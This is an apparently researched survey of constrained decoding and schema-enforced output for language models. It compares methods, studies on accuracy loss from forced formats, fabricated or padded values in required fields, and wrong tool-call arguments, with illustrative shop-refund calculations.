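Dang and colleagues estimate *c* with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that they train to imitate the language model. The simpler model's next token depends only on a hidden state, not on all the text so far, so a program can calculate exactly how likely that model is to finish with a valid output within the token limit. They use this estimate to guide several partial outputs at once, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. This procedure, called sequential Monte Carlo, approaches *Q* as the number of partial outputs grows, even if the guidance is poor.

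On SQL queries, Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary masking and a single output got 59.8% right. Using eight partial outputs with the same mask raised this to 67.2%, and using the hidden Markov model raised it to 69.1%. A mask that accounted only for the token limit, without the hidden Markov model, reached 69.0%, so nearly all of the gain over ordinary masks at that setting came from making sure outputs could finish.

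Özgü and colleagues use less computation with SHIM, a small statistical model that predicts *c* from the parser's position in the grammar, the progress through the current word and the candidate token. They train it on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, labelled valid or invalid. With Mistral-7B, its logistic-regression version came closer to *Q* than masking did on 12 of 14 grammars for a small language of bit operations, and on three of four SQL queries. Four queries is a very small sample, and they measured only the distance to *Q*, not whether the SQL returned the right answer.

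*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself. During training, the model generates several outputs for each input with the mask on, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. One score measures how probable the output is given the input, and the other measures how well the frozen copy could reconstruct the input from the output. Training then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, this improved on ordinary masking by 9.8 points on average. However, the trained 8B model scored 78.7% at identifying the people, places and organisations in a text, while the original 8B model scored 85.7% with beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs and returns the most probable.

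The methods differ considerably in the amount of computation they need. In the table, the times for ASAp and SHIM come from Özgü and colleagues' test on the 14 grammars, where masking took 3.0 seconds per output. The other figures come from each method's own paper.

| Method | Cost in advance | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|
| ASAp | None | 16.6 seconds per output; about 84 minutes for one output with a full SQL grammar |
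| AdapTrack | None | 20% to 60% more runs of the model than masking |
| Hidden Markov model | About 2 to 5 hours on a graphics processor | 3 to 10 times as long per token as with no mask |
| SHIM | 1,000 outputs and up to five minutes of fitting per grammar | 2.5 to 3.6 seconds per output |
| GrammarRL | Reinforcement learning for each grammar | Same as masking |

SHIM looks like the best choice for a shop that uses one schema for thousands of refunds, if SHIM's results also hold for JSON. An agent that gets a new tool schema in every conversation can't prepare for each one, so AdapTrack would suit it better.

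### The model's own preferences

All of these methods except GrammarRL aim at *Q*, which only restores the model's own preferences among valid outputs. In Dang and colleagues' test on function calls, every call fitted its schema once the hidden Markov model guided 16 partial outputs, but about 28% of the calls still differed from the reference answer in their function or arguments.

Tuccio and colleagues found that training a model to favor outputs to which it assigns a high probability can worsen its results. When they trained their smallest model using only the score for how probable the output was, its result on classifying scientific abstracts fell from 38.4% to 28.8%.

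The shop's customer number has the same problem. The model gave the wrong last two digits a slightly higher probability than the right ones. If it is equally likely to complete a valid record after either pair, an exact correction doesn't change those odds, and the stranger still gets the €40 more often than the customer does.

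## Whether forcing a format makes answers worse

Correcting the odds between valid records restores the model's own probabilities, but the required format may have made those probabilities worse. Suppose the lamp came in a discounted set of three, so the model has to calculate the refund. In a prose answer it can write out the calculation first, but it can't do that if the format requires the amount straight after the customer number.

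### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared plain-text answers with structured answers produced by several methods. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set answered correctly when the prompt asked for plain text, JSON, or JSON with a given schema.

| Model | Plain text | JSON | JSON with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
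| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 87 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76 | 75 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 65 | 49 |

None of these runs used constrained decoding, so it can't have caused the losses. Claude's drop may not reflect worse reasoning, because 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse. But GPT-3.5 lost 27 points even though its answers almost always parsed.

Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, which doesn't enforce a schema. On a task called Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of several words, every GPT-3.5 answer in JSON mode put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so the model produced its answer before any reasoning. A schema that requires `reason` first would prevent this.

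The losses did not extend to every task or model. In classification, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers. With GPT-4o mini and full schema enforcement, accuracy fell from 95% to 92% on GSM8K but rose from 83% to 86% on Last Letter.

The company .txt, which makes the Outlines engine, replied that the comparison was unfair and that the researchers had made mistakes. It reran the three reasoning tasks and got slightly better results with structure than without: 78% versus 77% on GSM8K, 77% versus 73% on Last Letter, and 44% versus 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The company has a commercial interest, but the rerun shows that a large loss is avoidable.

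### Feasible mass

The case against masking itself got a more precise form in March 2026. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, start from the feasible mass, which is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at one step:

$$\alpha = \sum_{j \in A} p_j$$

Masking divides the probability of every allowed token by α, so *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ/α. A standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then has a simple form:

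$$\sum_{i \in A} q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i \in A} q_i \log \frac{1}{\alpha} = \log \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The last step works because the *q*ᵢ add up to one. If the mask blocks nothing, α is 1 and log(1/α) is zero. In the two-field refund record, the mask left 66% of the probability at the currency, which gives log(1/0.66), or 0.42 with natural logarithms. Suppose the model was most likely to start with "Sure" and gave the opening brace only 1%. Forcing the brace gives log(100), or 4.6. These values add up along the record, so the two steps total 5.0.

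This sum measures how far the mask pushes the model from what it would have written, not how much worse the answer gets. Every valid record starts with a brace, so forcing the brace doesn't change the relative odds of valid records, however improbable the brace was. Forcing it can still make answers worse, because a model may answer less accurately after a brace than after three lines of working. Methods for approximating *Q*, the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, wouldn't help with this, because even exact sampling from *Q* would give the worse answers.

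Reddy and colleagues also show that masking can change the expected score by at most the square root of half the total cost. Once the total cost exceeds 2, this limit is above 100 percentage points and rules nothing out, and the cost of the single brace is already above 2.

In one small example, a model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and may write only a record with an `answer` field. It answers 27, which is the value of the intermediate step 2*x* − 1. When the model writes out a solution before filling in the record, it gives the right answer, 14, with near certainty.

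### Drafting before formatting

Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, which Reddy and colleagues propose, does this for every request. The model first writes a draft without a mask, then writes the record with the mask on and the draft in its context. The draft makes the required tokens more probable and gives the model room to reason. The table shows results on GSM8K, where an answer counts only if it is right and fits the schema.

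| Model size (parameters) | Format in prompt only | Masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 3 billion | 59.1% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| 7 billion | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 76.8% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| 14 billion | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

The draft helped even though the schema for ordinary masking already let the model reason in a list of steps before the answer. Some of the gain may come from writing more text. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, the draft raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 15.0% to 38.2%. When both methods had 600 tokens in total, the gain shrank to 3.4 points, although that limit also cut the draft to 300 tokens.

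The second step can also turn a correct draft into a wrong final answer. In four models, the researchers scored the final answer as wrong for between 16% and 27% of the correct drafts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was about a quarter, even though all its final records fitted the schema in a separate run. That seems high for a step that is mostly copying, so the scorer may have marked some correct answers as wrong. A schema check would not flag any real errors in records that fit the schema.

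Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking causes most of the loss in accuracy. On MATH500, the 14-billion-parameter model got 76.0% right with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the schema, and 47.6% when they added the mask. Across six models, the mask lowered accuracy by between 9 and 28 points. But the scores without a mask include right answers in a format that the receiving program would reject. A shop that feeds the record into a payment system needs answers that are right and also in the right format. When the researchers required both, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% without the mask and 47.6% with it, and the mask never lowered any model's score by more than 0.4 points.

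### The cost of asking

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick reached the opposite conclusion about the mask. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language. They counted a correct answer even if its format was wrong, and ran the same prompts with and without a mask so that only the decoding differed.

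For the six models with downloadable weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and applying the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they tested. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present without the mask.

Structured answers were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the format made them much shorter or much longer. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened them in only two.

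Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored one to three points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format than they did in free text. The older GPT-5 nano scored about five points lower. Lee and colleagues can't say why, because the companies don't publish how they trained these models.

Masking alone made answers much worse in one case. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a grammar enforced XML, but only about three when the same prompts ran without the grammar. With the grammar, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The output was still valid XML, so a program that checks only the format would accept it. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars.

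### Harder problems and heavier schemas

Whether forcing a format makes a closed model's answers worse may depend on how much the format demands. In *Capacity, Not Format*, published in June, Fan (2026) used 100 competition mathematics problems and a 1,774-character JSON prompt requesting the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and the answer. Because a long prompt could itself confuse a model, Fan added a control prompt requesting the same analysis in prose.

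| Model | Short free-text prompt | Long prose prompt | Long JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36 points mostly because almost half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it lost only 4.7 points. In a real program, most of the truncated answers would have caused obvious errors. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and still lost 28 points, so the format seems to have interfered with the reasoning, at least for that model.

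A light schema, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, lowered neither model's score by more than a point. This probably explains why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, since their schemas were about as simple. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56% to 17%. Forcing GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call cut its score from 60% to 10%, because it usually wrote the arguments without reasoning first. A shop that forces its model to call a refund function should therefore let the model reason before the call, or at least put a reasoning field before the amount.

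Fan doubts that the strongest models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder set, but the difference is only seven problems out of 133 and could be chance. The result for Sonnet is also less reliable than it looks in the table. In a related batch, Sonnet scored 93% with the long JSON prompt, then 60% and 63% in two later reruns. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, which is possible but untested. None of Fan's experiments used a grammar to block tokens, so they don't settle the argument about masks.

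### A proof that masking cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published in October, offer a proof that masking doesn't lower accuracy if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Let *w*\* be the right answer and let αₜ be the feasible mass at each step on the way to it. Masking gives the right answer the probability

$$M(w^*) = \frac{P(w^*)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n} \geq P(w^*)$$

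because no αₜ is greater than 1. The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on three conditions.

The proof assumes that the reasoning is fixed and that the mask applies only to the answer. If the model reasons inside the JSON record, the mask can change the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the answer better or worse.

Forcing a format can make answers worse if the constraint rules out the right answer. In one test, a mask blocked the labels "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". The accuracy of Qwen3-4B fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

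Finally, a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong in the proof, which makes some of the gains very large. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% with masking, but only 0.2% of its unmasked answers had parsed. Nguyen and colleagues counted even valid JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code block markers, which a developer could strip with one line of code. They argue that this was fair because the prompt and the schema didn't allow the markers.

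The inequality also holds for every wrong answer that fits the format. In the refund-reason example, the mask left the probability of `arrived_damaged` at 39%, consistent with the theorem, but raised that of `broken_by_customer` from 1% to 61%. Accuracy did not fall, but the system now wrongly records in most cases that the customer broke the item.

The experiments support a more modest claim. With matched prompts, masking equalled or beat free generation for nearly all of the models. When a model already followed the format, enforcing the format alone changed little. Adding knowledge about the answer to the mask helped more. On Last Letter with four names, Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote a small JSON record. Its accuracy stayed at 53.6% when the mask enforced only the format, and rose to 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one case, the model found the letters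 a, a, d and y in its reasoning, then answered "aaday" without a mask and "aady" with the four-letter mask.

Stricter format rules can also lower accuracy. Reddy and colleagues found that requiring a whole number instead of text in the answer field lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score to 63.0%. They report the score without that rule as 73.2% in one place and 81.6% in another, so the size of the drop is unclear.

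### How far the studies agree

The studies mostly agree that reasoning inside a required format can lower accuracy, particularly for weaker models, hard problems and complex schemas, and that letting the model reason freely before it formats the answer recovers much of the loss. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who defend masking, got better results from most models when the reasoning stayed outside the JSON.

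Studies disagree about how much the mask adds to the loss. Part of the disagreement comes from scoring, because a mask looks harmful when right answers in an unusable format are counted as correct, and harmless or helpful otherwise. But Lee and colleagues also counted unusable answers, and their mask lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with the 9 to 28 that Reddy and colleagues report. How the researchers identified right answers may account for some of the gap. When Lee and colleagues replaced an automatic text comparison with a language model as judge, the measured loss on the same 500 mathematics problems fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, because the text comparison had missed right answers in unfamiliar notation. Nobody has rescored the answers from Reddy and colleagues this way, so it is not known how much of the gap this explains.

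### From loud failures to silent errors

Accuracy doesn't tell the shop what happens to the records that would have failed. Suppose that without a mask 70% of the records are right, 10% are valid but wrong, and 20% are invalid. These numbers are only illustrative. If the mask removes the invalid records and keeps the odds between the others, 70/80 or 87.5% are right and 10/80 or 12.5% are wrong. For 10,000 refunds, this means:

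| Outcome | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 7,000 | 8,750 |
| Valid but wrong (silent error) | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Invalid (loud failure) | 2,000 | 0 |

Of the 2,000 loud failures, 1,750 become correct refunds and 250 become silent errors. Accuracy rises, but more wrong payments go out, and the shop no longer gets any warnings.

Retrying has the same effect. Many systems generate the output again when validation fails, according to JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*. This is rejection sampling, so if the prompt stays the same, it produces the figures in the table's last column.

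The calculation assumes that every request is equally difficult. Suppose instead that half are easy and half are hard. Easy requests produce 95% right records and 5% invalid ones, while hard requests produce 45% right, 20% valid but wrong and 35% invalid. The overall shares are still 70% right, 10% valid but wrong and 20% invalid. After retries, all the easy records are right, but 20/65, or 31%, of the hard ones are wrong. The shop now makes about 1,540 silent errors instead of 1,250. Seven out of eight invalid records came from hard requests, so an invalid record was a useful sign that a person should take a look, and the retries removed that sign.

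Real measurements show the same shift. In tests by Lee and colleagues, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of right answers, valid or not, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. They don't report how many outputs were valid but wrong. If valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to be right, the share that was valid but wrong rose from about 24% to 41%, and the share that was valid and right rose from about 32% to 51%. Even without this assumption, at least 36.5% of the masked outputs were valid but wrong. For Gemma 2 on GSM8K, at most 0.2% of the outputs were valid but wrong before masking, and about 13% were afterward.

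Whether the mask saves money depends on the cost of each kind of failure. In the illustrative table, it removes 2,000 loud failures and adds 250 silent errors, so it saves money only if a silent error costs less than eight times as much as a loud failure. If an employee can sort out a failed record for €5, the break-even cost of a silent error is €40, which is what the shop loses when it refunds the lamp to a stranger.

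## Fabricated and wrong values in valid records and tool calls

A required field can push a model to invent a value, as with the order number that the shop's customer never gave.

### Forms with no way to say "unknown"

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models a question they could not answer. Forty social media posts came with the number of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, and the models had to describe how people had reacted. The posts and the question stayed the same, and only the output format varied:

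- two to four sentences of prose
- a JSON record that allowed `insufficient_evidence` or null in every field
- a JSON record that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a typical reaction

An escape value, such as `insufficient_evidence` or null, lets the model mark an answer as unknown. The table shows the percentage of answers with invented content.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
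|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in all 40 cases when it had to fill in required fields, although 39 of its 40 prose answers included a statement that it had no replies to base an answer on.

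The last column mostly shows whether a model filled in the form or refused, because the fixed list had no value for "unknown" and every record that followed the schema counted as fabricated. Most of the open-weight models also invented reactions in prose, so the form can't be the main cause of their errors. GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that the form contributes to fabrication.

The study has other limits. It has a single author and uses artificial inputs. Each percentage is based on 40 to 53 answers, so a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. Usman used code to score the JSON records but a language model to score the prose, and reached the four closed models through command-line tools, which may add their own instructions.

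A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or could use escape values. When the fields were required, it made up the customer's sentiment in all 20 records, usually from details such as the ticket's priority, because that field accepted only values from a fixed list and left no room for a disclaimer. It made up complaints in three records and never made up a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

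### Escape values and refusals

Adding an escape value to every required field takes almost no effort, and it cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 invented content from 100% to 0%. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B's rate fell to 60%, but the other eight still invented content at least 92% of the time.

Usman then enforced the schema with constrained decoding for five open-weight models. In 200 records, the models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, but made up everything else in those records. The decoding mask always allowed the escape values, so the models rarely used them because they gave them a low probability.

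Instructions did not reliably prevent invented values either. Telling models not to infer sentiment cut invented content in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. When fields were required, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models, with ten trials per model. It worked for Phi-4, which wrote null in every field, but a mask that enforced the schema would have blocked those nulls.

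Haiku and Opus did well with required fields because they broke the format. In all 40 trials, Haiku explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON would crash, which at least makes the failure obvious. For the support tickets, Opus returned a JSON object of its own design with the status `insufficient_data` and a reason. That object doesn't fit the schema, but it parses, so a developer could write code to handle it. The models could refuse only because the prompt requested the format and nothing enforced it. Usman did not run the Claude models with enforced decoding, so we don't know what Haiku would write if a mask blocked its refusal.

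Developers who train their own models can teach them to use an escape value. *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to fill in records from dialogues and contracts. One yes-or-no field recorded whether a flight was refundable. Fine-tuning reduced the loss on this field by 55% for the smallest model but increased it by 12% for the largest. Loss is higher when the model gives the right value less probability. The paper's explanation is that many training examples contained no evidence for the field, so the model learned to write whichever value was most common. Adding the value `ambiguous` to the schema and relabelling those examples cut the loss on fields with restricted values by 21% to 58%.

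The paper also reports on a method that needs no retraining, in which the software writes an escape value whenever the probabilities of the model's two most likely values are too close. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but it had varying effects on how many correct answers were left. The method also requires access to the token probabilities.

### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also require more items than a document contains. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) used 558 real documents, including emails, meeting transcripts, receipts and job advertisements. Each contained between zero and six of the items that the model had to list. One email contained a single request, but the schema in the prompt required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

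The model had to list all the requests under the prompt and at least three under the schema, so no truthful answer could satisfy both. Barali and Paudel decided before the main experiment that a short list was the right answer. They argue that a developer writes a schema before seeing any document, and that a short list is correct data, unlike a padded one. Others could disagree about which instruction should take priority, but "Thanks, Alan" is a wrong entry under either one because it is not a request.

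The table gives the average results of eight open-weight models on documents with fewer items than the stated number, which was three or five.

| What the model was told | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% |
| "Up to" the number, in the prompt | 42.7% |
| "Exactly" the number, in the prompt | 50.9% |
| Maximum in the schema, not enforced | 35.7% |
| Minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% |
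| The same minimum, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed as an item | 51.0% |

Models often listed too much even when given no number, so only the increase of about 21 points is due to the minimum. That increase disappeared when the document already had enough items. The 90.1% for the enforced minimum is mostly due to the mask, which rules out a short list, but models could still have filled the extra places with something like "none found" and usually didn't. Explicitly allowing "N/A" helped considerably, though the two smallest models still padded more than 80% of their lists.

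The line saying that fewer items are fine worked best on average, but it made the models more cautious in general. They missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the prompt gave no number. Leaving out the minimum avoids these extra misses.

Minimums of three or five are rare. In the public schemas that Geng and colleagues collected, only 0.3% had a list of text or objects that must contain at least two items, and 7.7% had one that must contain at least one. Even a minimum of one caused errors when the document had nothing to list. The models still listed something 34.9% of the time with no minimum, 42.3% when the schema showed a minimum of one, and 82.4% when the mask enforced it. When "N/A" was allowed, the rate fell to 30.0%.

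Checking that every item occurs in the source document would catch invented items, but it would miss most of the padding, which was real text from the document, such as the sign-off. When the minimum was not enforced, about 47% of the extra items passed such a check.

A source check can also reject correct values in tool calls. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a correct value can reach a call. The model may copy it from the conversation, take it from an earlier tool's result, use a default, change its format or infer it. In one of the paper's examples, the correct vehicle number for a car rental appeared almost 3,000 characters into an earlier search result, so a program that compared the number only with the customer's message would reject it.

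Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, which may pad lists less. GPT-5.5, a closed model, invented complaints in only three of Usman's 20 tickets, even though the schema set a minimum number. Six other open-weight models, run on commercial services, also padded their lists, so padding is not limited to small models or to one way of running them.

### Asking again after a validation error

Many software libraries send an invalid record back to the model with the error message. If a list is too short, that message prompts the model to add items.

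Barali and Paudel did this once for every list shorter than the minimum. Before the retry, 10.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's short lists had too many items, and afterward 69.0% did. For Kimi K3, a much larger model, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The retry thus often replaced a truthful list that failed validation with a wrong one that passed. Adding "fewer is fine" to the error message might help, but they did not test it.

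Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason first raised its share of padded lists from between 43% and 47% to between 81% and 83%. In almost nine out of ten padded cases, the reasoning included a statement that the document had too few items.

A retry makes sense when the error is only in the format, such as a missing bracket. If a value is missing, the program should check whether the source contains one before retrying.

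### Valid tool calls with wrong arguments

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a public test that compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran part of it with and without schema enforcement.

| Model | Valid calls, without and with enforcement | Right calls, without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
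| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% |

Llama and Mistral already produced valid calls, so the mask had no invalid ones to remove. For Qwen, it cut invalid calls by 15.5 percentage points, but correct calls rose by only 5.5 points, so calls that were valid but wrong rose from 32.5% to 42.5%. By the break-even calculation for the shop's refunds, enforcement at these rates saves money only if a silent error costs less than about 1.6 times as much as a loud failure. The test was small, with 40 questions per category in each of five runs.

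Verma also tested requests that none of the available functions could handle, where the right response is to make no call. Qwen made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama in 79.0% and Mistral in 46.0%. Mistral and Llama were almost equally good at choosing arguments, so a test limited to requests the functions can handle would not show this difference. Forcing the model to call a function removes the option to make no call, which is the tool-call version of an escape value.

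Enforcing a schema can also make a tool call's arguments less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 requests to schedule a meeting. All its records fitted the schema even without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share with correct values from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 records that were wrong under enforcement, the only error was the duration. For example, one user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

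The proof by Nguyen and colleagues rules out such a drop if the prompt stays the same and the mask allows every correct record that the model would otherwise write. At least one of these conditions therefore probably failed. For instance, the mask may have required a different field order or different spacing, which a validator ignores. Larger models may not react this way, but the case shows why developers should compare values in a sample of records before and after turning enforcement on.

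Ray also measured the shift from loud to silent errors in 15,000 answers to simple puzzles from three models, each with under two billion parameters. Enforcement raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100%. The share that was both valid and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), a paper from Apple, examines which parts of a tool call go wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote test scenarios and matching tool calls for seven sets of tools, with a schema enforced, and a stronger Gemini model judged the calls. All the arguments were right in only 42% of the 391 records. Wrong values were the most common problem, with 223 records, followed by wrong formats (35), types (31) and argument names (11). These categories must overlap, since they add up to more than the number of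 imperfect records. Masks are good at preventing the less common errors.

Some of the errors had a clear cause in the tools' design. Seven tools for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, had an argument called `ref`, which meant where to start the list of changes in one tool and what to compare against in another. For Redis, a database, the model often left out the optional expiry time when the scenario called for temporary storage. That call is valid and stores the right data, but the data never expires. Clearer argument names might prevent the errors with `ref`, though Karumuri and colleagues did not test this. A judge model from another company's model family also found that wrong values were by far the most common problem, but no person checked the results.

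*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) gives some examples of wrong values that have the right type, all from a small Qwen model on the Berkeley test. When a user wanted a five-pound bag of rice, the model ordered five items of rice. It also misspelled Serena Williams's first name, which it only had to copy. One tool numbered centuries so that the 1700s were 18, and when the user asked about France in the 17th century, the model entered 16 instead of 17.

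### Calls to web services

Maninger and colleagues' constraints rule out illegal addresses, request methods and arguments. The researchers tested them on 395 tasks that required a JavaScript call to Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets or Slack. The table shows the results, averaged over open-weight models released before 2025. In the last column, the models already had the right address and method and had to write only the arguments.

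| Method | Complete call right | Arguments right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 26% |
| Documentation in the prompt | 22% | About the same |
| Constrained decoding | 28% | 57% |

The averages exclude models that produced no runnable code, but the constraints improved every model. The gain was much larger than Verma found, probably because the models knew little about these services and often invented names. The constraints supplied part of the missing knowledge.

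With the constraints, about 81% of the complete calls could run and 28% were right. Roughly half ran and used only permitted names and types, but differed from what the task required. When the model wrote only the arguments, about 28% of calls ran but were wrong.

Giving the models documentation reduced invented names, but many models then added permitted arguments that nobody had asked for. One they often added was an Asana option, listed in the documentation for every address, that formats responses for people to read while debugging. With both documentation and constraints, the models wrote a complete call correctly more often than with constraints alone, but they did worse when they only had to fill in arguments.

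### Extraction scored value by value

Some benchmarks now score each value in a record as well as the format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* tested 21 models on questions about texts, scanned documents and meetings, and gave them the scans and meetings as text so that image and speech recognition would not affect the scores. The best model got 83.0% of individual values exactly right for the texts, 67.2% for the scanned documents and 23.7% for the meetings. Of the records produced by GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, 99.3% fitted the schema but only 46.9% were right in every field.

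These scores probably overstate how often a record would cause harm. "United States" counts as wrong if the answer key says "American", and so do right values in the wrong order. But some errors are real, and a format check cannot detect them. For example, one output described a person as an "American country music artist" when the source text supported only "country music artist". JigsawStack, the company that wrote the benchmark, included its own model, which came sixth.

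*ExtractBench* scores different fields by different rules. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ slightly, and a company name may appear in another form. It also distinguishes values the model left out from values it invented where the answer should be null. In the valid records, 72.9% of the fields were right, but these records came mostly from the easier documents because the hard ones rarely produced valid output. For sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The 12.5% figure understates accuracy, because an entire nested list of athletes could fail over differences in its structure even when most of the names and times were correct.

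### Units, time zones, identifiers and dates

Many wrong values come from a conversion that the schema leaves to the model. In an example from *ReflectPO* (2026), a tool took a spending limit in dollars, and the user wanted a limit of 20,000 Chinese yuan. The right argument was 2,857.14. Copying the user's number would give a valid call with a limit seven times too high.

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found that Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 unit conversions wrong, not counting differences in notation. Of these 301 answers, 265 were off by exactly a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. A program with a rough expected range for the value can easily catch such errors, but a schema that only requires a number accepts all of them.

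One remedy is to have the model only copy values and leave any conversion to ordinary code. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) used models to read values off graphs in physics papers. One graph showed the square of the quantity the database stored. The instructions at first left the conversion partly to the model, so both the model and the software might take the square root, or neither might, and the result was off by about eight orders of magnitude. The researchers then required the model to return the values as plotted and name the quantity, so that the software converted them exactly once. The error for that paper fell to 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%. They also added a check on the size of the values, because a model could still convert them without being asked. The spending-limit tool could work the same way if it had separate fields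 for the amount and the currency.

Time zones cause similar errors. JSON Schema's date-time format requires an offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Suppose the shop sends a courier to collect a lamp from a customer in Kathmandu at nine in the morning. Nepal is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC. If the model rounds this to six hours, the record is still valid, but the courier comes 15 minutes early. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) lists this among the common errors of current models, along with choosing the wrong one of two identical times on the night when clocks go back and getting the date wrong across the International Date Line.

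*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) classified 200 wrong answers by an older model, Llama3-70B, to questions that combined times and places. In 48.2% of them, the model had used the wrong difference from UTC for at least one place, and in 25.3% it had mishandled daylight saving time. A schema could instead have separate fields for the local time and the city, and a program could look up the offset in a time zone database. When clocks go back, one hour occurs twice, so the program would still have to ask which occurrence was meant.

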